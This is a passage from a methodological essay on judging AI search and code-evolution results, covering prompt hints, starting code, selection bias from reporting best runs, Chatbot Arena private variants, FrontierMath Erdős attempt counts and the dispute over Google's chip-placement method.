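| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
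| Largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The study is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve. One author works at Sakana AI, which developed the system, and one of the system's developers helped with the runs. Gideoni and colleagues also adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it was not competitive under the default settings.

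Because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, several of these rankings may be due to chance. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve was clearly ahead of both baselines. Gideoni and colleagues think all the methods could probably reach the same level with enough money, but they had not done so here with 20 dollars.

AlphaEvolve's largest lead is on the kissing number, the number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found 593, one more than the previous record, while the baselines stopped at 438. Its search method or budget could explain the lead, but its designers had also chosen a helpful formulation. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the designers fixed the number of balls in advance and gave each pair whose centres were at a distance $d$ below 2 a penalty of $2 - d$, so the search could reduce the overlaps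 gradually. Nobody has reported what the two baselines achieve with that formulation and a comparable budget, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate method contributed.

### The same prompt for every method

ShinkaEvolve's prompt for circle packing includes the best known sum, 2.635, and advice such as placing larger circles in the centre and considering the corners carefully. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with the minimal prompt from their main comparison, and kept everything else fixed, including the initial program. They also gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to the two baselines.

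| Method | Minimal prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Best known packing in 1 of 3 runs | Best known packing in 3 of 3 runs |
| Independent sampling | 2.632 | 2.626 |
| Sequential sampling | 2.63590 | 2.621 |

The experiment suggests that the hints help ShinkaEvolve, but three runs per prompt are too few to measure how much. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded anyway, all three runs with the expert prompt would still succeed by chance one time in five.

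The other two rows are more surprising because the expert advice made both baselines worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers of ShinkaEvolve wrote the prompt after seeing their own system's mistakes. Such advice would do little for a method that makes different mistakes. In an earlier version of their study, a different hint did help independent sampling. Given a function that computes the best radii exactly, the method found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve.

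This complicates the usual advice to give every method the same prompt. A shared prompt removes one unfair advantage, but it may still favour one method if it was developed for that method. A minimal prompt avoids this problem, though it may hide how well a method uses good advice. Researchers could report results both with a minimal prompt for all methods and with a prompt developed for each method with similar effort.

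### A larger set of functions

The uncertainty inequality shows the effect of the search space most clearly, because every method got the same result in the original space. For a function $f$, let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If $f$ is even and neither $f$ nor its Fourier transform $\hat f$ is positive at zero, then $A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C$ for some constant $C > 0$ that does not depend on $f$. Mathematicians want to know the largest such $C$. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on $C$, so a search can try many functions and keep the one with the smallest product.

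Both AlphaEvolve and the methods in the comparison first searched functions of the form

$$f(x) = e^{-\pi x^2} \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n\, H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right), \qquad N = 3,$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials named after Hermite and the search chooses the coefficients $\alpha_n$. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, which makes them easy to score. Gideoni and colleagues raised $N$ to 7. They also rescaled the polynomials, which prevents numerical errors but does not change which functions are available. With the same 20 dollars, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. Searching the original space had only lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new formulation gained roughly 20 times as much.

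The new value is not a record, since Georgiev and colleagues cite a published bound of 0.32831 and an announced one of 0.3102. They also gave AlphaEvolve a different formulation, in which it chose the positions of certain roots of a polynomial instead of coefficients. With six roots it matched 0.32831, and with twelve it reached about 0.3216, compared with 0.3521 under the earlier formulation. They did not hold the budget fixed, so this comparison is looser than the one at 20 dollars, but it supports the same conclusion. In each case mathematicians had worked out the formulation, and the search found the numerical values.

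### Telling a search that a better answer exists

Some hints contain no method. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with $q$ elements, so the plane has $q^2$ points. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The whole plane is the simplest example, and the task is to leave out as many points as possible.

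When $q$ is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of $q \log q$. The team then reran the experiment with the hint that sets of size $q^2 - q^{3/2} + O(q \log q)$ were possible, where the last term is a smaller correction. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and later found several constructions of the size in the hint. For $q = 101^2 = 10{,}201$, $q^{3/2}$ is about 1.03 million and $q \log q$ is about 94,000 (with natural logarithms), so the difference is large even allowing for the unknown constants.

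The hint may have worked by showing that the first constructions were far from the best, which the score alone could not show. It may also have led the language model to draw on published work, since a construction of this size was already in the literature. Georgiev and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each version, so luck may also have played some part. A report that gave only the final sets would leave out the sentence that seems to have made them possible. The value to beat in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing prompt is the same kind of hint, though many authors would probably regard it as part of the task description.

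### Starting from good code

In other cases, people supplied working code. A difference basis for $n$ is a set of whole numbers in which every number from 1 to $n$ is the difference of two members, and the aim is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by $n$. The record was a set of 128 numbers for $n = 6166$, which gives $128^2/6166 \approx 2.6571$. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve could not beat this without expert advice. After they showed it correct code for a classical construction, Singer difference sets, it reached 2.6390. AlphaEvolve found the improvement, but Georgiev and colleagues rightly say that it depended on that code.

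Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, studied the influence of example code more systematically by estimating how strongly each part of a prompt affects the program a language model writes. In all six models, the strongest influence per token came from either the example code or the short instruction to refine that code or write something new, and the weakest came from the example's score. A search may therefore depend a lot on the code it starts from, even when the prompt also includes that code's score.

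Huang and colleagues then tested a simple hill-climbing search over programs, which started from established optimisation algorithms and returned to them every ten steps. It had a better average rank than six other methods, including ShinkaEvolve, in five of six combinations of benchmark and language model. But the other methods started from a program for random search. For one of the two benchmarks, the researchers had also chosen the example algorithms from those with the best known results on each problem. They disclose these differences, and the results support their conclusion about the value of strong starting code. Finding out which search method is best would require giving all seven the same algorithms.

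Such a study should also report how the supplied code scores before the search begins. If an initial program scores 90 and the final one 92, the search has added two points, but a reader who sees only the 92 may attribute the whole score to the search. The dispute over Google's chip-placement method includes a similar question about starting positions supplied by other software.

### What people change between runs

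The prompt and initial program of the final run may come from many earlier runs. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* each created an average of about 200 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The study is based on interviews, messages and usage logs, and its authors work at Google DeepMind. It reports that users commonly launched a short experiment, watched what it did, changed the setup and started again. They let an experiment run for several days only when they were satisfied with the setup.

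In one exchange about such changes, a mathematician wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible, but the search had stopped improving. A member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that the score gave the search too little guidance, because a solution with six cuts scored the same however close it was to needing only five. They discussed giving partial credit for the edges that five cuts could reach, with a high penalty for each missed edge. The mathematician warned that cutting 99 per cent of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Readers who saw only a final set of cuts would not know about this discussion, although the search might have failed without it.

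Some of the knowledge comes from the software, so users can benefit from a designer's choice without knowing it. An assistant drafts the problem description, initial program and evaluator from a user's short request, and its instructions contain techniques that the AlphaEvolve team had learned. For kissing numbers, for example, it guides users towards evolving a time-limited search that improves a set of points, because experts had found that this works better than asking for the points directly.

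Participants also had trouble keeping track of their own changes. One said that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult", and another asked for a tree of all the modifications. If researchers cannot remember what they changed during the work, they are unlikely to reconstruct it correctly when they write the paper. A log has to start with the first experiment and should preferably be automatic.

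People may soon intervene more often during a run, too. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) present an interface that lets an expert suggest an idea, merge two programs or ban an unpromising one while the search continues. The eight engineers and researchers they interviewed before building it wanted this kind of control, though one doubted whether merging programs by hand fits the idea of evolution. Even a complete record of the initial setup would then omit the changes the expert made during the run.

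### Separating the contributions

Researchers can measure how much one part of the setup contributes by changing only that part and running both versions often enough to distinguish its effect from chance. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the language model on the first autocorrelation inequality. They ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one, and found that the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. Their Nikodym experiment also changed only one thing, but they don't state the number of runs, so readers can't judge its effect as precisely.

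Changing one part at a time can still mislead when the parts affect each other. The expert prompt appeared to help ShinkaEvolve and harm the baselines, so its contribution depends on the method. Researchers have to test combinations to detect this. Two methods, two prompts and two initial programs make eight combinations, and running each three times at 20 dollars a run would cost 480 dollars per problem. That is affordable for circle packing but not for a search that takes days on many machines. For such a search, it makes sense to test the part that seems most likely to explain the success and to say that the others remain untested.

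Readers can check the new difference basis without knowing how it was found, but a claim that AlphaEvolve found it should come with a report of the attempt without advice, the code that people then supplied, and the score before and after. In general, authors who credit a method should publish the initial program with its score and the exact text of every prompt, including any instructions added by the software. They should also list each formulation they tried and its best result, because readers who see only the last formulation can't tell whether the search or the reformulation led to the improvement.

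For each change a person makes, a short entry is enough if it gives the time, the old and new versions, and what the person had seen that prompted the change. The last item is easy to forget. If someone turns an idea from a promising program in one run into a hint for the next, they have passed information between runs, as a genetic algorithm does from parent to child. A report that presents the second run as a fresh start therefore leaves out part of the search.

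## Attempts, budgets and discarded runs

A log of every experiment also shows how many attempts a result took. Without that number, readers can't tell a method that usually works from one that worked once in forty tries. If the scoring is noisy, the best score is partly luck, and luck tends to account for more of it as the number of attempts grows.

### Why the best score is too high

The *selection effect* is the upward bias in a score that comes from reporting the best of several noisy attempts. Suppose a search produces 40 candidates, each with a true score of 70. The evaluator's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so most measured scores fall between 66 and 74. The search keeps the candidate with the highest measured score, which is the one with the largest upward error.

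To find how large that error is on average, measure errors in standard deviations. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that a single error is below $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ for the height of the bell curve at $x$. All $k$ errors are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^k$. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest error, whose average is

$$m_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, k\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{k-1}\, dx.$$

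For 40 candidates, $m_k$ is 2.16, so the winner appears 2 × 2.16 = 4.3 points better than it is. A paper would report 74.3 for a system whose true score is 70. With the same noise, the bias for other numbers of candidates is:

| Equally good candidates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias of the best score, in points | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

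In practice, candidates differ in quality. If their true scores have standard deviation $\tau$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best measured score is on average $m_k\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the mean. A fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of this lead is real, and the rest is luck. With $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 2 points, the best of 40 candidates appears to be 6.1 points above the mean, but only half of that lead is real.

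Some evaluators have no noise. The radii of a given packing of 26 circles always add up to the same sum, so the best of 40 packings is as good as its score, and a claim about that packing holds however many attempts it took. A claim about the search method still needs the number of attempts, because anyone who runs the search once should expect an average result, not the best of 40.

### The expected best of several runs

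Researchers who have logged $n$ runs can calculate what somebody would get on average by launching $k$ runs and keeping the best. Sort the final scores from the lowest, $x_1$, to the highest, $x_n$. The run in position $i$ is the best of a group of $k$ if the other $k-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ runs below it. Counting the groups gives

$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\; x_i .$$

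Suppose five runs of method A score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and five runs of method B score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Among the ten pairs of A's runs, the better score is 10 in four pairs, 4 in three, 3 in two and 2 in one, which averages 6.0.

| Runs launched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Method B | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6 |

B leads with one run, and A leads with two or more. Someone who can do only one run should choose B, which beats A in 80 per cent of single-run comparisons. Someone who can do several, and can recognise the best one, should choose A. But without the run that scored 10, A would lose at every number of runs. When $k$ equals $n$, the formula returns the score of the best logged run, so the figure for the largest number of runs depends most on a single lucky result.

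Jesse Dodge and colleagues made this kind of curve known in language processing with *Show Your Work* (2019). They proposed that papers report the expected best validation score as a function of how many settings the researchers had tried. A related formula covers runs that either succeed or fail. If $c$ of $n$ logged runs succeeded, a random group of $k$ includes at least one success with probability

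$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Gideoni and colleagues estimated how often independent sampling would match ShinkaEvolve on a smaller budget, using 2,000 programs they had already sampled.

### More runs or longer runs

A budget for code evolution can go toward more runs or more iterations per run, which Oved and colleagues call width and depth. They write that papers usually report one run, sometimes up to three, with the number of iterations chosen by habit. In their own comparison of EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, they ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 8,000 proposals per method on each task. The same language model wrote all the programs.

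In the Cloudcast task, the program must plan how to send data to many destinations at low cost. The ranking of the methods depends on the number of runs (scores are in thousandths, and higher is better).

| Method | Expected score from one run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX moves from last place to first. On a geometry problem about triangles, AdaEvolve leads with one run and EvoX leads with forty. But on circle packing, EvoX is slightly ahead of AdaEvolve with both one run and forty.

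The best division between width and depth also varies. On a task about distributing work among machines that run language models, Oved and colleagues found that the best use of a tenth of the budget, about 800 proposals, was 4 runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. With the full budget, EvoX needed only 32 runs of 60 iterations to reach its best score, so more than three quarters of the 8,000 proposals brought no improvement.

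These results are good evidence that a ranking from a single run can mislead. They are weaker evidence about which method is best, because each score in the right-hand column comes from one program, and another forty runs might not put EvoX first again. Oved and colleagues calculate how often a smaller budget gives a different order from the full one. This probability necessarily falls to zero at forty runs of 200 iterations, because they define the full-budget order as the standard of comparison. They also chose which divisions of the budget to recommend after looking at the same forty runs, so their recommendations partly reflect chance variation in those runs.

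The paper concludes that its recommendations "cost no extra runs", because they only require calculations on logged runs. This is true for a team that already has forty runs, but most have far fewer, and the paper's limitations section says the protocol needs many more model calls than a single-run comparison. Gideoni and colleagues got 25 to 40 programs per dollar from ShinkaEvolve. At that rate, 8,000 proposals would cost $200 to $320 for each method and task, or $3,000 to $4,800 for the whole comparison. These estimates are rough because the models differ.

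The protocol also doesn't include a way to divide a budget in advance. Oved and colleagues say that predicting the best division without first exploring the grid is an open problem. They also take the results of short runs from the logs of long ones. This assumes that a search planned for 60 iterations behaves like the first 60 iterations of a search planned for 200, which may be wrong for a method that adapts to its remaining budget. They count proposals instead of all model calls, so any extra calls a method makes to revise its own strategy don't count against its budget.

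A team that can do only five runs can still report all five final scores. Readers can then apply the formula and see how little data supports the figures for four or five runs.

### Scaffolds chosen by luck

Selection distorts results more when evaluations are expensive, because researchers then keep their tests small. Gideoni and colleagues demonstrated this with *scaffolds*, programs that call a language model several times to solve a problem. Scoring one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10.

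The scaffolds answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions in each year's set. During the search, every scaffold answered the 2024 questions three times, which gave 90 answers to score. The researchers then tested the winner on the 2025 questions. They compared ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another code-evolution system, with independent sampling, which here meant asking a language model for 50 scaffolds and keeping the one with the best score. They also included a majority-vote scaffold, which needs no search. The model answers each question five or ten times, and the most common answer is used.

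All the scaffolds found by search lost more than 10 per cent in accuracy from the 2024 questions to the 2025 questions. The majority votes lost only about 5 per cent, so the 2025 questions were probably somewhat harder, but that explains only part of the drop. Every scaffold found by search also did worse than the majority vote on the 2025 questions.

Noise can explain much of the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three it is about 0.5 × √(60/3) = 2.2 points. For 50 equally good scaffolds $m_k$ is 2.25, so the best one's score would be about 5 points too high. This is close to the difference between the two drops, if the paper means percentage points. The calculation is rough because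 the noise estimate comes from a majority vote and the real scaffolds were surely not equally good.

When Gideoni and colleagues scored the winning scaffolds again with ten repetitions, the scores on the 2024 questions fell. Independent sampling, which had seemed the best of the three searches, lost its lead over ShinkaEvolve. The estimated probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from independent sampling in a single test was 49 per cent.

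Repeating the evaluation sixty times for every candidate would take far too much computation, so they recommend an *evaluation cascade*, which uses most of the evaluations on promising candidates. For example, scoring 50 scaffolds three times each and the top ten another ten times takes 150 + 100 = 250 rounds of questions, while scoring all 50 ten times takes 500. Independent sampling, combined with a cascade and a selection rule based on how often a scaffold beats all its rivals, found a scaffold that outperformed all the earlier ones. It did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, a method found without a search.

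The later rounds reduce the selection effect but don't remove it, because somebody still picks the winner by its score in those rounds. So the published score should come from a further test that wasn't used to pick the winner. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers and a 95 per cent confidence interval for that test.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company that trains several versions of a model and publishes the best one is also selecting. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. A model rated $d$ points above another should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their contests, which is 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points and just under 52 per cent for a lead of 11.

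Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tracked unnamed models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Companies could test many variants and publish only the rating of the one they preferred.

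To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a company that may keep the higher of two ratings benefits from this noise. With intervals of about ±21 points, submitting two copies would raise the kept rating by about 6 points on average.

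The larger dispute is about how much is gained from having many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. After 3,000 votes, the win rate of an evenly matched model has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6.3 rating points. The best of 50 identical variants should score about 2.25 standard deviations above their average, which is about 14 points.

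The simulations differ so much because they measure different things. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the original chart, Arena distinguishes finding a truly better variant from picking a lucky one, and argues that finding better variants is part of a benchmark's job. Under the formula with $\tau$ and $\sigma$, if the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise had a standard deviation of 6.3, the best rating would be about 42 points above the average variant, and only about 4 of those points would be luck.

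Arena therefore has a good case that a published model's rating is nearly right, and Singh and colleagues have one that comparisons between companies can be misleading, because a company that enters many models can outrank one whose models are better on average but that entered only once. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena is defending its own leaderboard and several of the critics disclose that they work at Cohere, which submits its own models.

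They also disagree about who knew of the option. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy and found no private variants from academic laboratories. Arena says it published the policy in March 2024 and lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows. The critics want Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a provider can test, for example to three at a time. Arena announced instead that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes reduce the luck, but if they are added to 3,000 old ones, three fifths of it remains. A rating from new votes alone would contain none. Readers would still not learn from either rating that there were 27 variants.

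### Two solutions or five

A proof either passes a computer check or fails, so no success is a lucky score, but readers still need to know the number of attempts to interpret a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave language models 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which software can verify proofs. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and four other models solved none.

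The team then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different configurations of the surrounding software. Across all attempts, it solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed. The benchmark run cost roughly 20,000 dollars, and all the attempts together cost over 220,000 dollars. Both "two of 68" and "five of 68" are true, but only the first can be compared with the other models' scores of zero, because those models had no extra attempts. Pooling attempts usually raises the total even without larger budgets. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which uses different mathematics problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each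 of two runs and eight different problems across both.

The size of the budget affects the score just as much. In the benchmark run, the solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost 218 and 247 dollars. With a limit of 200 dollars, the score might have been zero, although a model that knew it had less money might have worked differently. The software also applied the limit incorrectly at first, because OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices. It used an older model's prices, which were about half as high, so attempts could actually spend up to 572 dollars. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the recorded token counts and removed problem 1, which the model had solved for 405 dollars in that run. They could not have corrected the score from three to two without the token counts.

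By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in the benchmark. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), separately lists solutions from the benchmark run, from the team's other attempts and from outsiders, so readers can tell which ones count towards a score.

Complete accounts of what was tried are unusual. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI results in mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) adds that the most impressive results had come from AI companies, which had disclosed little about the experiments behind them. If a company announces ten solved problems, readers can check the proofs, but they can't work out the success rate without knowing how many problems it tried. Some teams provide this number. Georgiev and colleagues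 report on all 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve, including failures and problems they tried only briefly. Another group ran a proof-search system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection, and reported nine solutions.

### An account of every attempt

The basic record is a count of all attempts, with the result and cost of each. It should include discarded runs and explain why they were discarded. Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably exclude attempts that a technical breakdown ended before a verdict, and they state this rule. Gideoni and colleagues print a dash for each of three problems on which OpenEvolve failed to run. Such a failure can matter to a reader who is choosing software, even though it is not evidence about the quality of the search.

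The total cost should include failed attempts. The solution to problem 548 cost 363 dollars, but two other attempts failed, so someone should expect to pay more than that to solve it. If each run costs 20 dollars and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a success costs 400 dollars on average.

Authors should also state when they decided to stop. A team that stops at its first success, after $N$ runs, may report a success rate of $1/N$. If the true rate is $p$, the average of this figure is

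$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p},$$

which is 15.8 per cent for a true rate of 5 per cent. The team has reported every run and still overstates its success rate threefold on average. A number of runs fixed in advance avoids this bias. If the team continued because the early results looked promising, or stopped because a record appeared, the report should mention it.

A description of the selection rule includes which score picked the winner, who applied the rule and whether they chose it before seeing the results. Others can follow a rule like "the highest score on the validation questions", but if the rule is "the most promising program", they can't repeat the selection or estimate its bias from the number of candidates.

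If the scoring is noisy, a team has to make its final choice before testing the winner on new data. If it tests its top five candidates on that data and publishes the highest score, it has made another selection. With noise of 2 points and equally good candidates, that score would again be 2.3 points too high on average.

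## Whether others can repeat the search

A team can count its attempts honestly and still be wrong about why its search worked. The most direct test is for someone else to run the search and compare results. But "repeating" a search can mean several things, and succeeding at one is little evidence about the others.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and changing the setup

*Rerunning* a search means using the original code on the original problems. *Rebuilding* it means writing new code from the published description. *Changing the setup* means testing whether the conclusion holds for other problems, parameters or budgets.

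These plain words are safer than "reproducibility" and "replicability", because the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose definitions many computer scientists use, swapped the meanings of the two terms in August 2020. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) follows the new usage and classifies attempts to repeat a study by what they keep the same as the original.

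| What somebody does | Code and data | Random seeds | Problems, parameters, budget | Their term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns exactly | Original | Original | Original | Repeatability |
| Reruns with new seeds | Original | New | Original | Reproducibility |
| Rebuilds | New | New | Original | Replicability |
| Changes the setup | Either | New | New | Generalisability |

Rerunning ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing search with new seeds would test whether the record was luck. Rebuilding the system from its published description would test whether that description is complete, and would probably remove any programming error that had helped the original. Trying 27 circles instead of 26 would test whether the method works beyond the reported case.

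When a repeat with a changed setup gives a different result, López-Ibáñez and colleagues advise going back to the original problems and parameters, then to the original code, and finally to the original seeds. Each step rules out one explanation for the difference. Someone who changes everything at once and fails can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, the description was incomplete or the new code has a bug.

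### How Google's chip placement works

The best-documented dispute over repeating a search concerns chip design. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues searched for good positions for a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. They reported that in under six hours the search produced layouts at least comparable to those of human experts.

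A neural network places the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional program then places the small logic cells, which the software has already grouped into clusters. The score is a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate of how good the finished chip would be:

$$\text{cost} = \text{wire length} + \lambda \cdot \text{density} + \gamma \cdot \text{congestion}.$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that low-cost placements become more likely. Before the network started on a new chip block, the team pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 other blocks. They compared the results with layouts by human experts, with an academic program called RePlAce, and with simulated annealing, a search that moves macros at random and accepts fewer harmful moves as it goes on.

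Most of the test blocks came from Google's own AI chips and are confidential. In January 2022, Google released code and one open test design, a processor called Ariane.

### The attempt of 2023

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's method in a conference paper and again in a longer study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They concluded in the conference paper that simulated annealing and human experts did better than Google's method.

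They also found that Google had released two parts of the software only as compiled files, which people can run but not read. They reverse-engineered both parts, the cost calculation and the program that places the clusters. The code also differed from the article. The article describes connections between components by counting the registers that separate them, while the code uses only direct connections. Rebuilding the search from the article would therefore produce a different search from the one in the code.

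In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined this evaluation with an unpublished one from inside Google. He concluded that the method did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that the *Nature* article had withheld most of the inputs and some critical steps. Because the paper is a meta-analysis, its conclusions about performance are only as strong as those two evaluations. A peer-reviewed version, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, followed in 2024.

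Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method. The table compares the setups, including the later study's.

| | Google | Attempt of 2023 | Later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released network, pre-trained on 20 blocks |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
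| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | 200 suggested in the public instructions | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

Pre-training is the most serious item. Goldie and colleagues compare leaving it out to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. In their article, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the result that a pre-trained network reached in six hours. Cheng and colleagues answer that the released code had no pre-training scripts, and that Google's instructions described results without pre-training as "comparable or better" than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues reply that pre-training only means running the code on several examples, which had always been possible.

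Cheng and colleagues had a reasonable excuse for changing the chips, the computing power and the training, but because they changed all three at once, their 2023 result could not show which change was responsible. It was much stronger evidence about the released code as they ran it than about the method in *Nature*.

### The disputed starting positions

One disagreement was over a possible hidden assumption. When Google's software groups the small cells into clusters, it can use rough positions that a commercial design tool has already computed. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues found that using these positions shortened the final wiring by up to 10 per cent, compared with stacking all the cells on one point. This suggested that the commercial tool contributed to the software's results.

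Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived, because stacking the cells distorts the clusters. They left out the positions on one of Google's blocks and got a slightly better wire length, 5,133 instead of 5,176.

Cheng and colleagues no longer saw the benefit in their later study, which used newer code, longer training and a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The wiring was 3 to 7 per cent shorter without the tool's positions. Neither side therefore has evidence that the current code depends on those positions. The older version may have depended on them, but the group's two tests differ in too many ways to tell.

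### The later study

In September 2024 Google released its pre-trained network and named the method AlphaChip (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*). The release allowed Cheng and colleagues to answer the main objection. They still had half as many graphics processors and collecting processes as Google, but they trained for longer to compensate. They also cite a 2022 paper from Google's own team that recommends eight processors and describes additional collecting processes as a way to save time.

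They first checked their setup on the open Ariane design, for which Google had published a cost of 0.787. The pre-trained network reached 0.761 in their runs, so they were probably running it correctly. Simulated annealing did slightly better, with a cost of 0.750. The difference is about the size of the usual variation between runs on a similar design, but the annealed layout also had 14 per cent less wiring.

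Across nine other combinations of design and chip technology, annealing scored better than the pre-trained network on the cost function in six and produced shorter final wiring in seven. The network did better on one measure of timing in more than half of them. Human experts beat the network on the final measurements in five of the six cases with large designs. Pre-training did help on an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, where the network learned nothing useful without it. Even there, annealing found a better layout in 10 hours than the pre-trained network did in 189.

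This is good evidence against the claim that the method beats older ones on public designs. One weakness is that researchers look harder for errors when a result disappoints them, a general problem that López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe. Cheng and colleagues improved their annealing program considerably between the two studies, but left almost all of the settings for Google's method at their defaults. Kahng also led the development of RePlAce, one of the methods that Google claimed to beat. However, other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, independently repeated the annealing results.

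Neither side can rerun its work exactly. Google's training sometimes converged and sometimes failed on the same machine with the same input and random seed. Cheng and colleagues can't regenerate the clusters from their 2023 paper because the grouping program they used did not accept a seed. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the circuit descriptions behind the 2023 results and never received them. The designs, scripts and layouts for the later study are public.

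### What the documents settle

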